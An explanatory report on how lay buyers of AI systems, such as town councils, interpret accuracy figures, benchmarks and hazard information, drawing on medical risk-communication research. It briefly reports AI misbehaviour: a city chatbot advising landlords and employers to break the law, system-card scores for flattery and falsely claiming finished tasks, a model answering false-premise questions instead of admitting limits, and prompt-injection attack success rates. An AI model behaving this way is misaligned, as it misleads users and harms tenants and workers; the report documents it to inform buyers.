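# How non-expert buyers interpret information about the capabilities and hazards of AI systems

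## What must a buyer judge about an AI system, and why compare with patients?

Most people who choose an AI system, such as a parent paying for a homework tutor or a council officer signing a contract for a chatbot, have no technical training in AI. They rely largely on what developers and sellers publish. Some of this is capability information, which describes how well a system does a task, such as an accuracy figure or test score. The rest is hazard information, which describes what harm the system can do, how often and how badly. Medical researchers have studied for decades how lay people read such information, because patients have to weigh the benefits and harms of treatments. Far fewer experiments have tested how lay people read information about AI. In both fields, the practical problem is to present a risk so that a lay reader forms a calibrated judgment, meaning one that matches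 the measured facts.

### A town buys a chatbot

Suppose a town council wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about council tax, housing support and rubbish collection. Its officers need to judge how often it fails, how badly, for whom and compared with what, and then whether that is acceptable. Two chatbots that governments have already released to the public show how much work this takes.

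In May 2026, the UK's Government Digital Service (2026) launched GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from official guidance, in the government website's phone app. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked it about 26,500 questions in two pilots, and that its accuracy is now 90%, up from 76% in the earliest test. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with only part of a question. The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only the answers it gave, then about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, and a seller could truthfully advertise either 90% or 79%. Accuracy is also only one of six criteria in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat*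 (2026). The others include completeness, reliability (whether performance and answers stay consistent) and whether the answer sticks to the official text. A system can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so how often it fails depends on which criterion the buyer uses.

Buyers must also judge how severe an AI system's errors could be. In 2023, New York City released a chatbot to help business owners with local rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that reporters tested it the next year and found that it gave advice that would have led owners to break the law. It suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal rent vouchers, and that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. An incomplete answer about a tax form might waste an afternoon, but these answers could have led to someone losing a home or part of their wages.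 The people harmed would have been tenants and workers, not the business owners using the chatbot, so an average error rate among users would not account for them.

The officers also need something to compare the chatbot with. Government Digital Service reports that its chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. A town could also compare a chatbot with other options, such as the staff on its own phone line. Even a chatbot that gives worse answers than the staff may be useful when the office is closed.

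Whether a system is acceptable is harder to judge. When the New York errors came out, the city left the chatbot on its website, and Mayor Eric Adams defended the decision while conceding that the answers were "wrong in some areas" (Associated Press, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024). His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" while looking for budget savings, and the city took it down in February 2026. The city had corrected some answers and added disclaimers in between, so Mamdani was probably judging a better version more harshly. How often a system fails, how badly, for whom and compared with what are, at least in principle, questions of fact, and well-presented information can help a buyer answer them. Whether the failures are acceptable also depends on money and on whose losses count.

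### Rates, reference classes and other basic terms

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%, for how likely an event is, such as a 10% probability that the next answer is wrong. A frequency gives the rate as a count out of a round number, such as 10 wrong answers in 100. Because a count has to be a count of something, a frequency needs a reference class, the set of cases that the rate refers to.

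Readers who are not told what a percentage refers to supply their own reference class. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a primer for designers of patient decision aids, gives the example of the antidepressant fluoxetine. A doctor tells patients that they have a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that 30 to 50 of every 100 people on the drug will develop one. Some patients may think they will have a problem in 30% of their own sexual encounters.

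The town could make a similar mistake with "90% accurate". Suppose the chatbot answers 100 questions, 20 of them about housing support, and gets 8 of those 20 wrong and 2 of the other 80. Its overall error rate is 10 in 100, but for a resident who asks only about housing support it is 40 in 100. Both rates are correct, each for its own reference class, and the vendor will probably put the lower one in its brochure.

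The base rate is how common something is before any test or alarm for it. GOV.UK Chat's pilots recorded 508 attempts to "jailbreak" it (trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply) among some 26,500 questions, a base rate of roughly 2 in 100. This matters to anyone buying a filter to catch such attempts, because even a good filter can wrongly flag some of the about 98 legitimate questions that come with every 2 jailbreak attempts.

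Buyers also see rates in pairs, for an old and a new version or for two different products. The absolute difference is the gap between the two rates in percentage points, while the relative difference expresses that gap as a ratio or as a percentage of one of the rates. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, an absolute difference of 14 points. In relative terms, accuracy rose by 18% and errors fell by 58%, from 24 to 10 in every 100 answers. All three figures correctly describe the same improvement, and a press office may choose which to report.

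Reading any of this takes numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including simple probabilities. For example, a buyer needs some numeracy to see that 1 in 25 is a higher rate than 3 in 100. Buyers who lack numeracy, or the time to use it, may rely instead on a trust cue, such as a seal, a grade or a well-known name, which invites trust without giving the evidence. Someone who sees a "certified" badge does not know whether 2 or 20 answers in 100 are wrong. In its first trial of the chatbot, Government Digital Service (2024) found that some users played down or dismissed the risk of wrong answers because the chatbot carried the GOV.UK name. At that stage, the answers were not yet accurate enough to meet the site's standard.

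### Model cards, system cards, benchmarks and leaderboards

The town's officers will come across four kinds of source, usually through a salesperson. One is the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a format of one or two pages describing what the model is for, what it is not for, and how well it performs for different groups of people and under different conditions. The intended readers include organisations deciding whether to adopt a system, policymakers and the people a model affects.

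A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a major new model, covering the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Few councillors will read it, and it would answer only part of their question, because a town buys a product built on a model. GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's models, but its errors also depend on which pages of guidance its search step finds and on the filters around it.

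A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models on the same material. The score is often the share of tasks that a model gets right. It describes only those tasks, though its label may imply a broader test. For example, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that the model GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to a subset called MATH-500.

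A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one benchmark or on a blend of several. A rank is easy to read, but it doesn't show how far apart the models are or whether the best one is good enough for a town. A buyer can rarely check a score against a second measurement. Reuel and colleagues collected results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party.

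Some published rates are not meant to forecast what a user will experience. In a plain-language web summary of its system cards, Anthropic (2026) gives scores for eight misleading behaviours, such as flattering the user or claiming to have finished a task that was not done. It notes that graders score each behaviour even in test sessions where it is unlikely to come up, so the scores are most useful for comparing models. A town that read such a score as the share of its residents the chatbot would mislead would make the same reference-class mistake as the patient on fluoxetine.

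### Why patients are a useful comparison

A patient deciding about an operation is in much the same position as the officers. The patient is a lay person, the outcome is uncertain, and the figures come from a party who knows far more and whose work the patient cannot check. The figures describe groups, while the decision concerns one case. Much of the mental work is also the same: finding the reference class, comparing two rates, and telling a large change from a small one described in large terms. None of these steps depends on whether the number refers to a side effect or a software error. Medical researchers have also run enough experiments that reviewers can pool trials of different formats.

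The comparison with patients has limits. A doctor has a professional duty to the patient, whereas the town's figures come from a seller. Providers generally have an incentive to reveal what is favourable and hide what is not, as Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI*. Public agencies rely largely on information from vendors, who often treat disclosure forms as marketing, as Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found in *Disclosure or Marketing*. A patient also usually has the operation once and bears the result, while the chatbot answers thousands of questions for other people. An error that any one resident may never see is therefore almost certain to happen somewhere in the town. If 10 answers in 100 were faulty, the 23,838 questions in the larger GOV.UK pilot would have produced nearly 2,400 faulty answers. Repeated use does let a buyer watch the system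 and change course. AI failure rates also depend heavily on the setting. When testers hid malicious instructions in material that Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 was reading, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 0.2% of the time in coding work and 24.4% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. Error rates can also be higher in live use than in a pilot. The UK's Home Office uses a tool to summarise asylum cases, and spot checks in live use found higher error rates than the pilot had, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026).

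These differences affect some medical findings more than others. A finding about understanding, such as which of two formats helps more people identify the lower rate, has a fair chance of holding for a chatbot. Findings about worry or choice are less likely to carry over, because dread of a disease and faith in a doctor also influence them. Only experiments with AI can show how much less likely.

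### What an experiment can show

Experiments on risk information measure five different things, and a format can improve one while leaving another alone or making it worse.

Comprehension is whether people understood the statement. To test it, a researcher shows participants the chatbot's error rate and asks how many of 100 answers will be wrong. The correct response is the one that matches the stated rate, even if that rate is inaccurate. If the vendor took the rate from a pilot that made the chatbot look more accurate than it is, participants who understand the statement perfectly will still expect too few errors.

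Perceived risk is how large or worrying the danger seems, typically rated on a scale such as 1 to 7. The scale has no correct answer. If a warning raises the average rating from 3 to 5, people have become more worried, which is an improvement only if they were not worried enough before.

Trust is an attitude, the extent to which people believe that a system will serve them well. Satisfaction surveys measure something similar. When the Government Digital Service surveyed app users, 73% found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied with it. The team analysed 45 responses, but even a larger sample would not show that users had judged the system well, because people can be satisfied with a wrong answer if they haven't noticed the error.

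Reliance is behavior, such as accepting an answer, handing over a task or signing a contract. It doesn't always match trust. A purchasing officer may distrust a chatbot and buy it anyway because the budget won't cover more phone staff.

Calibration is how closely people's judgment or use of a system matches the measured facts, so a study can show better calibration only if it has a known right answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. If people who read one leaflet guess 25 on average and people who read another guess 12, the second leaflet did better. If the researcher had asked only how worried the readers were, their answers would not have shown which leaflet was better. Averages can also mislead. If half the readers guess 0 and the other half guess 20, the average is 10 but nobody is right, so ideally a study also reports how far individual guesses were from the right answer.

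Experimenters can test whether people rely on AI systems appropriately by designing tasks with a known best choice. Erlei and colleagues set up a simulated market in which participants faced ten AI systems of differing quality and repeatedly decided whether to hand a task to one of them or do it themselves. The researchers had fixed each system's chance of being correct, so they knew the value of handing over a task. Participants who could see full quality information avoided the bad systems, so they evidently used the labels. Yet they handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with handing over everything. A trust questionnaire could not have revealed that shortfall. However, the best choice here was defined by expected performance, so participants who handed over less did not necessarily misread the information. Erlei and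 colleagues suggest that risk aversion may explain some of the reluctance, and a participant might also prefer making a mistake themselves to having a machine make it.

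## What are buyers told today, and what do they make of it?

Town purchasing officers rarely get the full quality information that some participants in the simulated market had. Researchers have examined what sellers write on a widely used disclosure form, and have interviewed officials and computer scientists who have to interpret the figures. Because interviewees describe their own reading of the figures, interviews can reveal confusion but can't measure how far anyone's estimate was from the true rate.

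### What sellers write on a disclosure form

The GovAI Coalition is a network of US state and local governments, formed in 2023, that produces shared tools for buying and overseeing AI. Sellers fill in its AI FactSheet by answering 23 open-ended questions on topics such as intended use, training data and performance. More than 300 public bodies use the form. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed sheets and checks them mainly for completeness, not accuracy.

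Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 sheets completed by sellers. Two reviewers with expertise in AI evaluation scored them from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information). Sellers did best at describing what their tool was for, with 16 sheets scoring 3. Twenty-two sheets scored 1 on evaluation and testing, and 22 scored 1 on training data. Twenty-one sheets gave no performance result, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a number.

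The numbers that did appear were hard to use. One seller reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer cannot tell which questions the seller asked, how many there were or who judged the answers. No seller reported a result on a public dataset, so a buyer cannot fairly compare one seller's 90% with another's 85%. Other sellers answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. A finance officer would want to know that, but it does not show how often the reports are wrong.

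The reviewers were experts, so their scores measure what the sheets contained, not what officials understood. Officials with less training are unlikely to have learned more from the sheets than the reviewers did. The sellers had also chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, and sellers who stay out of such schemes may well disclose less.

To find out why the sheets contained so little information, Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed 9 people from sellers and 10 from public agencies. Sellers treated the form as marketing, which is understandable when the registry may be the first place a customer sees their product. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Agency staff more often wanted evidence to help them decide whether the system suited their residents and whether its risks were acceptable, but they differed on the details they needed. One official cared only about how the product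 solved the problem, while another always asked about training data because of the risks to women and people of color. As a result, a seller puts a sales figure in a box labelled "performance" when the official may be looking for an error rate.

Even a candid seller may give a vague answer. Under US public records laws, a competitor may be able to obtain whatever a company writes to an agency, and one seller described its methods as "our edge". Many products also run on another company's model, and their sellers have no access to that model's training data. The reader therefore can't tell whether a vague answer reflects evasion, caution or ignorance.

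Some participants found the form more useful for opening a conversation with the seller. When a seller writes that poor operating conditions "totally depend on the use case", an official can describe the intended use and ask again. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form this way, not as the basis for a technical assessment, though this helps only officials who know what to ask next.

### What the law requires sellers to disclose

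The EU's AI Act will require more from sellers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applicants or assessing claims for welfare benefits. Article 13 requires these systems to come with instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", meaning the organisations that use them. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Most of the 39 FactSheets would not meet that requirement.

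This duty is not yet in force in December 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 13*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. A chatbot that only answers questions about local services would probably not count as high-risk even then.

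Article 50 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it requires providers to design their systems so that people know when they are interacting with an AI. Residents therefore learn that the council's assistant is a machine, but the disclosure gives the officer who buys it no information about its error rate.

Even when Article 13 takes effect, a buyer who receives an accuracy figure will still have to judge whether it is good enough.

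### City staff who ask for a number and cannot use it

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities who oversaw technology or its purchase. One, a privacy specialist, said that her department asked sellers for their R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model's predictions account for. "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" she said. Her department had asked the recommended kind of question but was no closer to a decision. The templates that cities use to question sellers deliberately let each city decide how good a score must be, because cities differ in how much risk they will accept.

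Other teams never asked about accuracy. One participant recalled buying a chatbot service without considering hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and said inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the seller. Sellers often left out basic facts unless a city requested them. The usual review of new software covers security, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers tend to assume that software does what its programmers intended, which is fair for a payroll program but leaves out the most important question about a chatbot, whether it will behave as intended.

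The way cities buy AI systems also limits what staff can learn about them. In a full tender at one city, ten employees scored each written proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications, then invited the top three bidders to give a live demonstration. Cities usually had to sign a contract before staff could use the system themselves. Staff get many AI tools without a tender, and possibly without any review, by using a free version, paying with a purchasing card below a spending limit or joining another government's contract.

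Staff who understood the information could not always stop a purchase. When one seller told an IT director that basic facts about its model's performance were "proprietary", she refused to buy, which her city's policy gave her the power to do. In other cities, reviewers lacked that power, and purchases went ahead although sellers had failed to meet the cities' standards.

The researchers found the seven cities through their contacts, and the cities were larger than most US local governments. Staff in smaller cities were more likely to feel behind, so the typical town is probably in a worse position than these seven.

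### Civil servants in Amsterdam

For *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), a team that included City of Amsterdam staff asked 18 of the city's employees, ranging from data scientists to managers and policymakers, how they chose language models. The employees found public leaderboards hard to navigate and could not connect a raw score to their own use of a model. Even technical staff did not know benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and problem-solving.

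Interviewees also said that raw scores would incline them to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another would work as well in practice and do better on other values. They were predicting their own behaviour, and nobody observed their actual choices. The prediction is plausible because a reader who doesn't know what 88% means can still see that it is higher than 84%.

The city's own tests show the risk of that habit. Samson and colleagues measured factuality (how well a model answers questions with known answers) and honesty (how often it admits that it cannot or should not answer). The honesty test contained 530 prompts in Dutch, some with false premises, such as a question about who the first female prime minister of the Netherlands was, although no woman had held the post. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest factuality score of the 31 models, 0.76, but acknowledged its limits on only 14%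 of the honesty prompts. The older GPT-4o scored 0.73 on factuality and 43% on honesty. A buyer who chose GPT-5 over GPT-4o for its factuality score would have gained 0.03 on that measure and got a model far more likely to answer when it should not.

Readers also disagreed about which information mattered. Seven members of the city's advisory board rated possible criteria, and six gave the top mark to inclusion, meaning that a model serves people equally whatever their background. When 429 users of the city's internal chatbot answered similar questions, they put quality and factuality far above inclusion and sustainability.

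### Whether experts read the scores better

If officials struggle only because they lack training, computer scientists should do much better. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight of them, mostly doctoral students, whom they found through the University of Waterloo in Canada. Five had little or no prior awareness of leaderboards for language models. One participant did not understand what it meant "if MMLU is 68% or 72%". A general training in computing evidently doesn't teach people to interpret these scores. (Whether a four-point gap is larger than chance would produce is a separate problem, to do with comparisons.)

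Expertise did help people doubt the scores. Seven of the eight participants knew that companies can tune a model to do well on a fixed benchmark. The three who worked on language technology knew leaderboards well, and one described a ranking as a way to narrow the search before testing models. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight distrusted rankings yet used them as rough guides. But their coding supports a weaker claim, since it records only three people using leaderboards as a filter, and one participant had never checked a ranking.

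Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and most tried models on their own tasks before choosing one. Developers elsewhere also seem to rarely discuss benchmark scores. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) classified 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found only 12 instances of discussion about benchmarks, seven of which concerned attempts to reproduce a published result. This is only weak evidence about how developers choose models, because people use these forums to ask about problems.

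These studies are too small to show how common any of this is among experts, but they suggest that experts rely largely on trying things out and asking people they trust. Towns can also ask their peers, as some US cities do through the GovAI Coalition, but trying a product is harder when they have to sign the contract first.

### Ratings instead of raw scores

After its interviews, Amsterdam built a public overview for readers without technical training. It shows factuality and honesty as coloured marks on a scale from 1 to 5, and bias as icons whose colour deepens as the measured bias rises. Cost and energy use appear as actual amounts. To produce a rating, the team converted each model's score to a level using fixed cut-offs. Five of the models in the results of Samson and colleagues show the effect:

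| Model | Factuality score | Factuality rating | Honesty score | Honesty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 3 | 0.34 | 2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.70 | 3 | 0.41 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.71 | 4 | 0.21 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 4 | 0.43 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 4 | 0.14 | 1 |

The ratings make GPT-5's weakness easy to spot, since a 1 now appears beside its 4. They also discourage readers from choosing GPT-5 over GPT-4o for a three-point lead in factuality. But any cut-off exaggerates small differences between scores on either side of it. Mistral Small and Mistral Large differ by one point on factuality and get different ratings, while Gemma and Mistral Small differ by nine points and get the same one. Samson and colleagues note that a one-point difference rarely matters to a government's decision.

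The same rating can also stand for very different rates. Models with a 3 for factuality score between about 0.6 and 0.7, while models with a 3 for honesty admit their limits on only about 4 in 10 of the prompts where they should. Someone who sees a 3 in both columns could reasonably conclude that the model is middling at both, when on honesty it fails more often than it succeeds. Some ratings barely separate the models, such as simplifying text, where 27 of the 31 got a 4.

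Samson and colleagues acknowledge the risk of oversimplifying, and recommend using the overview to draw up a shortlist, then testing those models on the actual task. The advisory board reviewed the overview before publication, but the team reports no experiment comparing choices made with the ratings to choices made with raw scores. The interviews gave the city good reason to replace the raw scores, but they cannot show that civil servants now judge the models more accurately.

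## Does it matter whether an error rate is written as a percentage, a frequency or a word?

A seller or a city can describe the same chatbot as wrong 2% of the time, wrong in 2 answers out of 100, or "rarely" wrong. In medical experiments, lay readers expect very different things when they see a word instead of a number, but using a percentage instead of a frequency seems to make little difference.

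### A review of 316 papers

Most of this evidence comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review that a US team published in 2025. The team searched for experiments up to 2020 that gave patients or other lay people the same health figures in two or more formats. It found 316 papers on probabilities, which yielded 1,119 findings. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) explains that the team counted one finding for each pair of formats on each outcome. A study that compares percentages, bar charts and icon arrays (pictures of, say, 100 small figures with the affected ones coloured) on three outcomes therefore yields nine findings.

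Two experts scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, based on the sample size, the statistics and the quality of the measures. They then grouped similar findings and graded the evidence. A "strong" grade requires at least two credible findings that agree, while a "weak" grade requires only one good experiment. Evidence is "insufficient" if there is too little of it or if the findings contradict each other. The grades describe the amount of evidence, so a weak grade does not mean the effect is small.

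The team also checked existing advice against the review. In 2021, experts from the International Patient Decision Aid Standards collaboration, which advises people who design leaflets and tools that set out a patient's options, published 35 recommendations on presenting probabilities. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, covers the fundamental ones, including a preference for numbers over words alone. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compares all 35 with the review. It reports strong support for using icon arrays, for giving rates the same denominator, and for avoiding verbal terms, the 1-in-X format and relative risks. Support was weaker for putting numbers in context and for labels that tell the reader whether a number is good or bad.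 Nothing in the review contradicted the recommendations, but Zikmund-Fisher helped write both the recommendations and the review, so the two are not independent.

The evidence is weaker on the simplest task, reading one probability. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) examined 218 findings on whether people could find, remember, compare, classify or calculate with a single probability, and graded most of the evidence weak or insufficient. The companion paper, *Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), covers how likely or worrying an event seemed and what people intended to do about it, and several of its conclusions are firmer.

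The review excluded studies of non-health information and studies of professional audiences. Both exclusions apply to a purchasing officer reading a chatbot's error rate, so using the review's findings for AI means extrapolating from research on health information.

### Percentages and frequencies

Studies conflict on whether people identify or recall percentages more easily than frequencies. In one highly credible experiment that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, people reading a table of drug facts identified percentages more accurately than rates per 1,000. A second experiment found no difference in recall, a third found slightly better recall for frequencies, and a fourth found the reverse. On calculation, three findings favoured percentages, five showed no effect, and one favoured frequencies with a shared denominator.

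The evidence on perceived likelihood is clearer. Ancker and colleagues discuss five findings that compare percentages with rates per 100 or per 1,000, and none showed a significant difference. A sixth did, but its percentages were in a table and its frequencies in running text, so the layout may have caused the difference. A town officer would probably judge "2%" and "2 in 100" to be about equally likely, though these experiments did not measure worry.

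*Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (Kube, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. (Nocebo side effects are symptoms that follow an inert treatment.) In its first experiment, 244 people read about four invented medicines and estimated their own chance of a side effect. Some read a percentage, such as a 10% chance of fever, and others a frequency, such as a 1 in 10 chance. Those who read frequencies gave higher estimates for the medicines with stated risks of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, but not for the one with a stated risk of 0.01%.

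The result is weaker evidence against ordinary frequencies than it looks. Every frequency that gave the chance of having the side effect was written as 1 in X, which is known to make risks seem larger. This may not fully explain the result, because other participants read the chance of not having the side effect, such as 9 in 10, and the researchers found no significant evidence that format mattered less for them. The answer scale also accepted only whole percentages, so nobody could enter 0.1% or 0.01%.

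The next two experiments did not replicate the difference. The researchers rubbed an inert cream on people's arms and told them it might cause itching. In the second experiment, 179 people heard either the risk of itching (25% or 1 in 4) or the corresponding chance of no itch. Among those told the risk of itching, the average expectation of itching was 38% with the frequency and 30% with the percentage, but the overall effect of format was not significant. In the third, 110 people heard a risk of 60% or 6 in 10. The percentage produced the higher average expectation, 51% against 42%, but this difference was not significant either. Experiments of this size could miss a small effect, but the direction of the difference changed between them, so they give little reason to choose one format over the other.

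Kube and colleagues nevertheless say there is consistent evidence that frequencies cause more concern. Their conclusion may differ from the review's partly because Ancker and colleagues counted 1-in-X separately from rates per 100. Differences among readers may also contribute, since Bonner and colleagues cite some evidence that frequencies look larger than percentages, especially to people with low numeracy.

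Published recommendations also conflict. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024), another systematic review, recommends counts out of 100 and advises against percentages, even for low values. Bonner and colleagues accept either for a single event, but prefer percentages for comparing separate events because the reader sees one number instead of two. Some evidence suggests that people understand a simple frequency better than a decimal for rates below 1%, although the experiments may partly have measured how well people move a decimal point.

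The format could matter for Claude Haiku 5.5's attack rates, which are 0.2% in coding work and 24.4% in operating a computer. A buyer may misread 0.2% as 2%, and could instead be told 2 in 1,000 and 244 in 1,000. The shared denominator is the important part because, according to four credible findings, people calculate more accurately when rates have matching denominators. This is one of the few strong results on single probabilities.

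### Extra decimals

Developers may report an accuracy such as 97.86% to look precise. A large study by Witteman and colleagues, which the review's experts rated highly credible, found that people remembered whole-number percentages best and that recall fell with each added decimal place, up to three. People also trusted figures with no decimals or one decimal more than longer ones, and saw a risk as larger when it was written with more digits, although the increase was not steady. The review grades the evidence for all of these effects as weak because each rests on a single finding.

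The decimal places in a percentage may mean very little. A chatbot that answers 137 of 140 test questions correctly has an accuracy of 97.86%, and one more wrong answer would lower it to 97.14%. "About 98%" is easier to remember and closer to the precision that a 140-question test allows. But an attack rate of 0.2% would round to zero, so very small rates are better written as a count out of 1,000.

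### Words such as "rare"

Words produce much larger errors than any choice between numerical formats. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomised trials in which people read a short leaflet about a medicine. Some leaflets described how often a side effect occurred with a word, and others with a number. The words came from a scale that the European Commission recommended for medicine leaflets in 1998. After reading, participants estimated the probability of the side effect. Those who saw the word gave higher estimates than those who saw the number:

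| Word | Meaning on the Commission's scale | Average estimate after the word, compared with the number |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | 32 points higher |
| Common | From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 35 points higher |
| Uncommon | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 11 points higher |
| Rare | From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 points higher |

A side effect described as "rare" should affect at most 1 in 1,000 people, but readers of the word put the risk above 10%, more than 100 times too high. In hypothetical decisions, readers who saw numbers instead of words said they were more likely to take the medicine, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale for "common" side effects and 0.4 for "rare" ones. They were also more satisfied with the information.

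Two groups of UK researchers ran all ten trials. They nearly always asked people to imagine needing the medicine, and they measured the answers straight after the reading, so the trials don't show what patients would have believed a month later. The trials also tested only the Commission's vocabulary, whose definitions few readers could have guessed, but other words may not do better. In a study in general practice that Büchter and colleagues cite, people took "almost never" to mean 9.9% on average and "rarely" to mean 7.5%. Everyday language may therefore have no word for a risk of 1 in 1,000.

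Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people react differently to other verbal terms than to the equivalent numbers, but the direction varies. In one study, words made low probabilities seem higher and high probabilities seem lower. Judging by the medical results, a buyer who hears that a chatbot's errors are "rare" might picture 7 to 10 wrong answers in 100. That estimate is too high if the true figure is 2 and too low if it is 15, and the buyer can't tell which from the word alone.

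Numbers reduce the problem but do not remove it. In the trials that reported it, between 9% and 50% of the people who read a number gave the correct probability afterwards. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some of the others had low numeracy and some thought their own risk was above average. In the first experiment by Kube and colleagues, people also put their own risk well above the stated one, but the researchers had told them that individual risk varies and invited them to use their own reasoning. A higher personal estimate is not necessarily a misreading. A housing officer told that a chatbot is wrong in 2 answers out of 100 may have good reason to expect more errors on housing questions.

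### A word beside the number

A common compromise is to give both the word and the number. Ellen Peters, a University of Oregon researcher who studies how people use numbers, and two physicians advise doctors to say that headache is a common side effect and occurs in 7% of people, instead of only calling it common (Okahata 2025, *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks*). *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* similarly recommends giving the range of numbers that a term stands for.

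The experiments support adding a number to a word more clearly than adding a word to a number. In the only trial of a combined format that Büchter and colleagues included, the word seemed to weaken the number's effect on both how likely people thought the side effect was and how much the information influenced their decision. They made that comparison after seeing the data and urge caution about it. Making Numbers Meaningful reports mixed findings. In one experiment, adding a word to a 1-in-X figure made the event seem more likely without making people more concerned, while in another it helped people answer questions about the figure. Bonner and colleagues, who include Peters, warn that combining the two may lead readers to overestimate the risk.

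This is a reason to describe a chatbot's error rate as "2 in 100 answers were wrong", without "only" or "rare". A seller who insists on using such a word should put the number next to it. Peters plans experiments to test which of the strategies recommended to doctors works best.

### Why the format might change the reading

One explanation is that the reference class is missing, which could lead a patient to misread the fluoxetine figure. Bonner and colleagues accept both "10% of people with pre-diabetes" and "10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes" because each states whose chance it is. If this explanation is right, a percentage that states its reference class should work as well as a frequency, which would fit the finding that readers see the two as equally likely. The patient decision aid criteria listed in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* also include stating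 the time period, which matters for any risk that builds up with use.

Formats also differ in mental effort, since a reader has to hold two numbers in mind for "2 in 100" but only one for "2%". This could explain why percentages sometimes work better for comparisons and calculations, and why longer decimals are harder to remember. It also fits a small experiment in which people recalled rates out of 100 or 1,000 better than rates out of 5,000 or 10,000, mostly because they forgot the larger denominators. Okahata reports Peters's point that patients given too much information may fall back on gut feelings, existing beliefs and other people's stories.

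Finally, a number can evoke a feeling. Kube and colleagues suggest that "1 in 100 people" reminds the reader that a real person is affected, whereas "1%" does not. Their first experiment is consistent with this but didn't test it, because participants estimated likelihood and weren't asked what they pictured. If they are right, the effect should depend on what the frequency counts, and "2 in 100 answers" probably does not bring people to mind the way "2 in 100 residents" does.

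The results may conflict partly because the explanations predict different things. An experimenter who asks people to compare two rates is mostly testing effort, while one who asks how likely a side effect feels may be testing emotion. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude from the whole review that no format is best for every purpose, and that a writer must first decide what the reader needs to do with the number.

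### What could "2% error rate" mean?

Suppose a seller tells the town that its chatbot has a "2% error rate". The town expects 300 questions a day from 150 residents, who ask two each, and its guidance covers 50 topics. The officers could understand the figure in at least three ways:

- If 2% of answers are wrong, the chatbot gives about 6 wrong answers a day.
- If 2% of users get a wrong answer, about 3 residents a day are affected, and they receive between 3 and 6 wrong answers.
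- If the chatbot is wrong on 2% of topics, it fails on one of the 50. That means 60 wrong answers a day if the topic is council tax and residents ask about it 60 times, or one a day if it is allotments and hardly anyone asks.

Even a buyer who takes the first reading can misjudge the risk to individual residents. A resident who asks ten questions has about an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if errors are independent. But a resident whose ten questions are all about the one topic the chatbot handles badly could get ten wrong answers.

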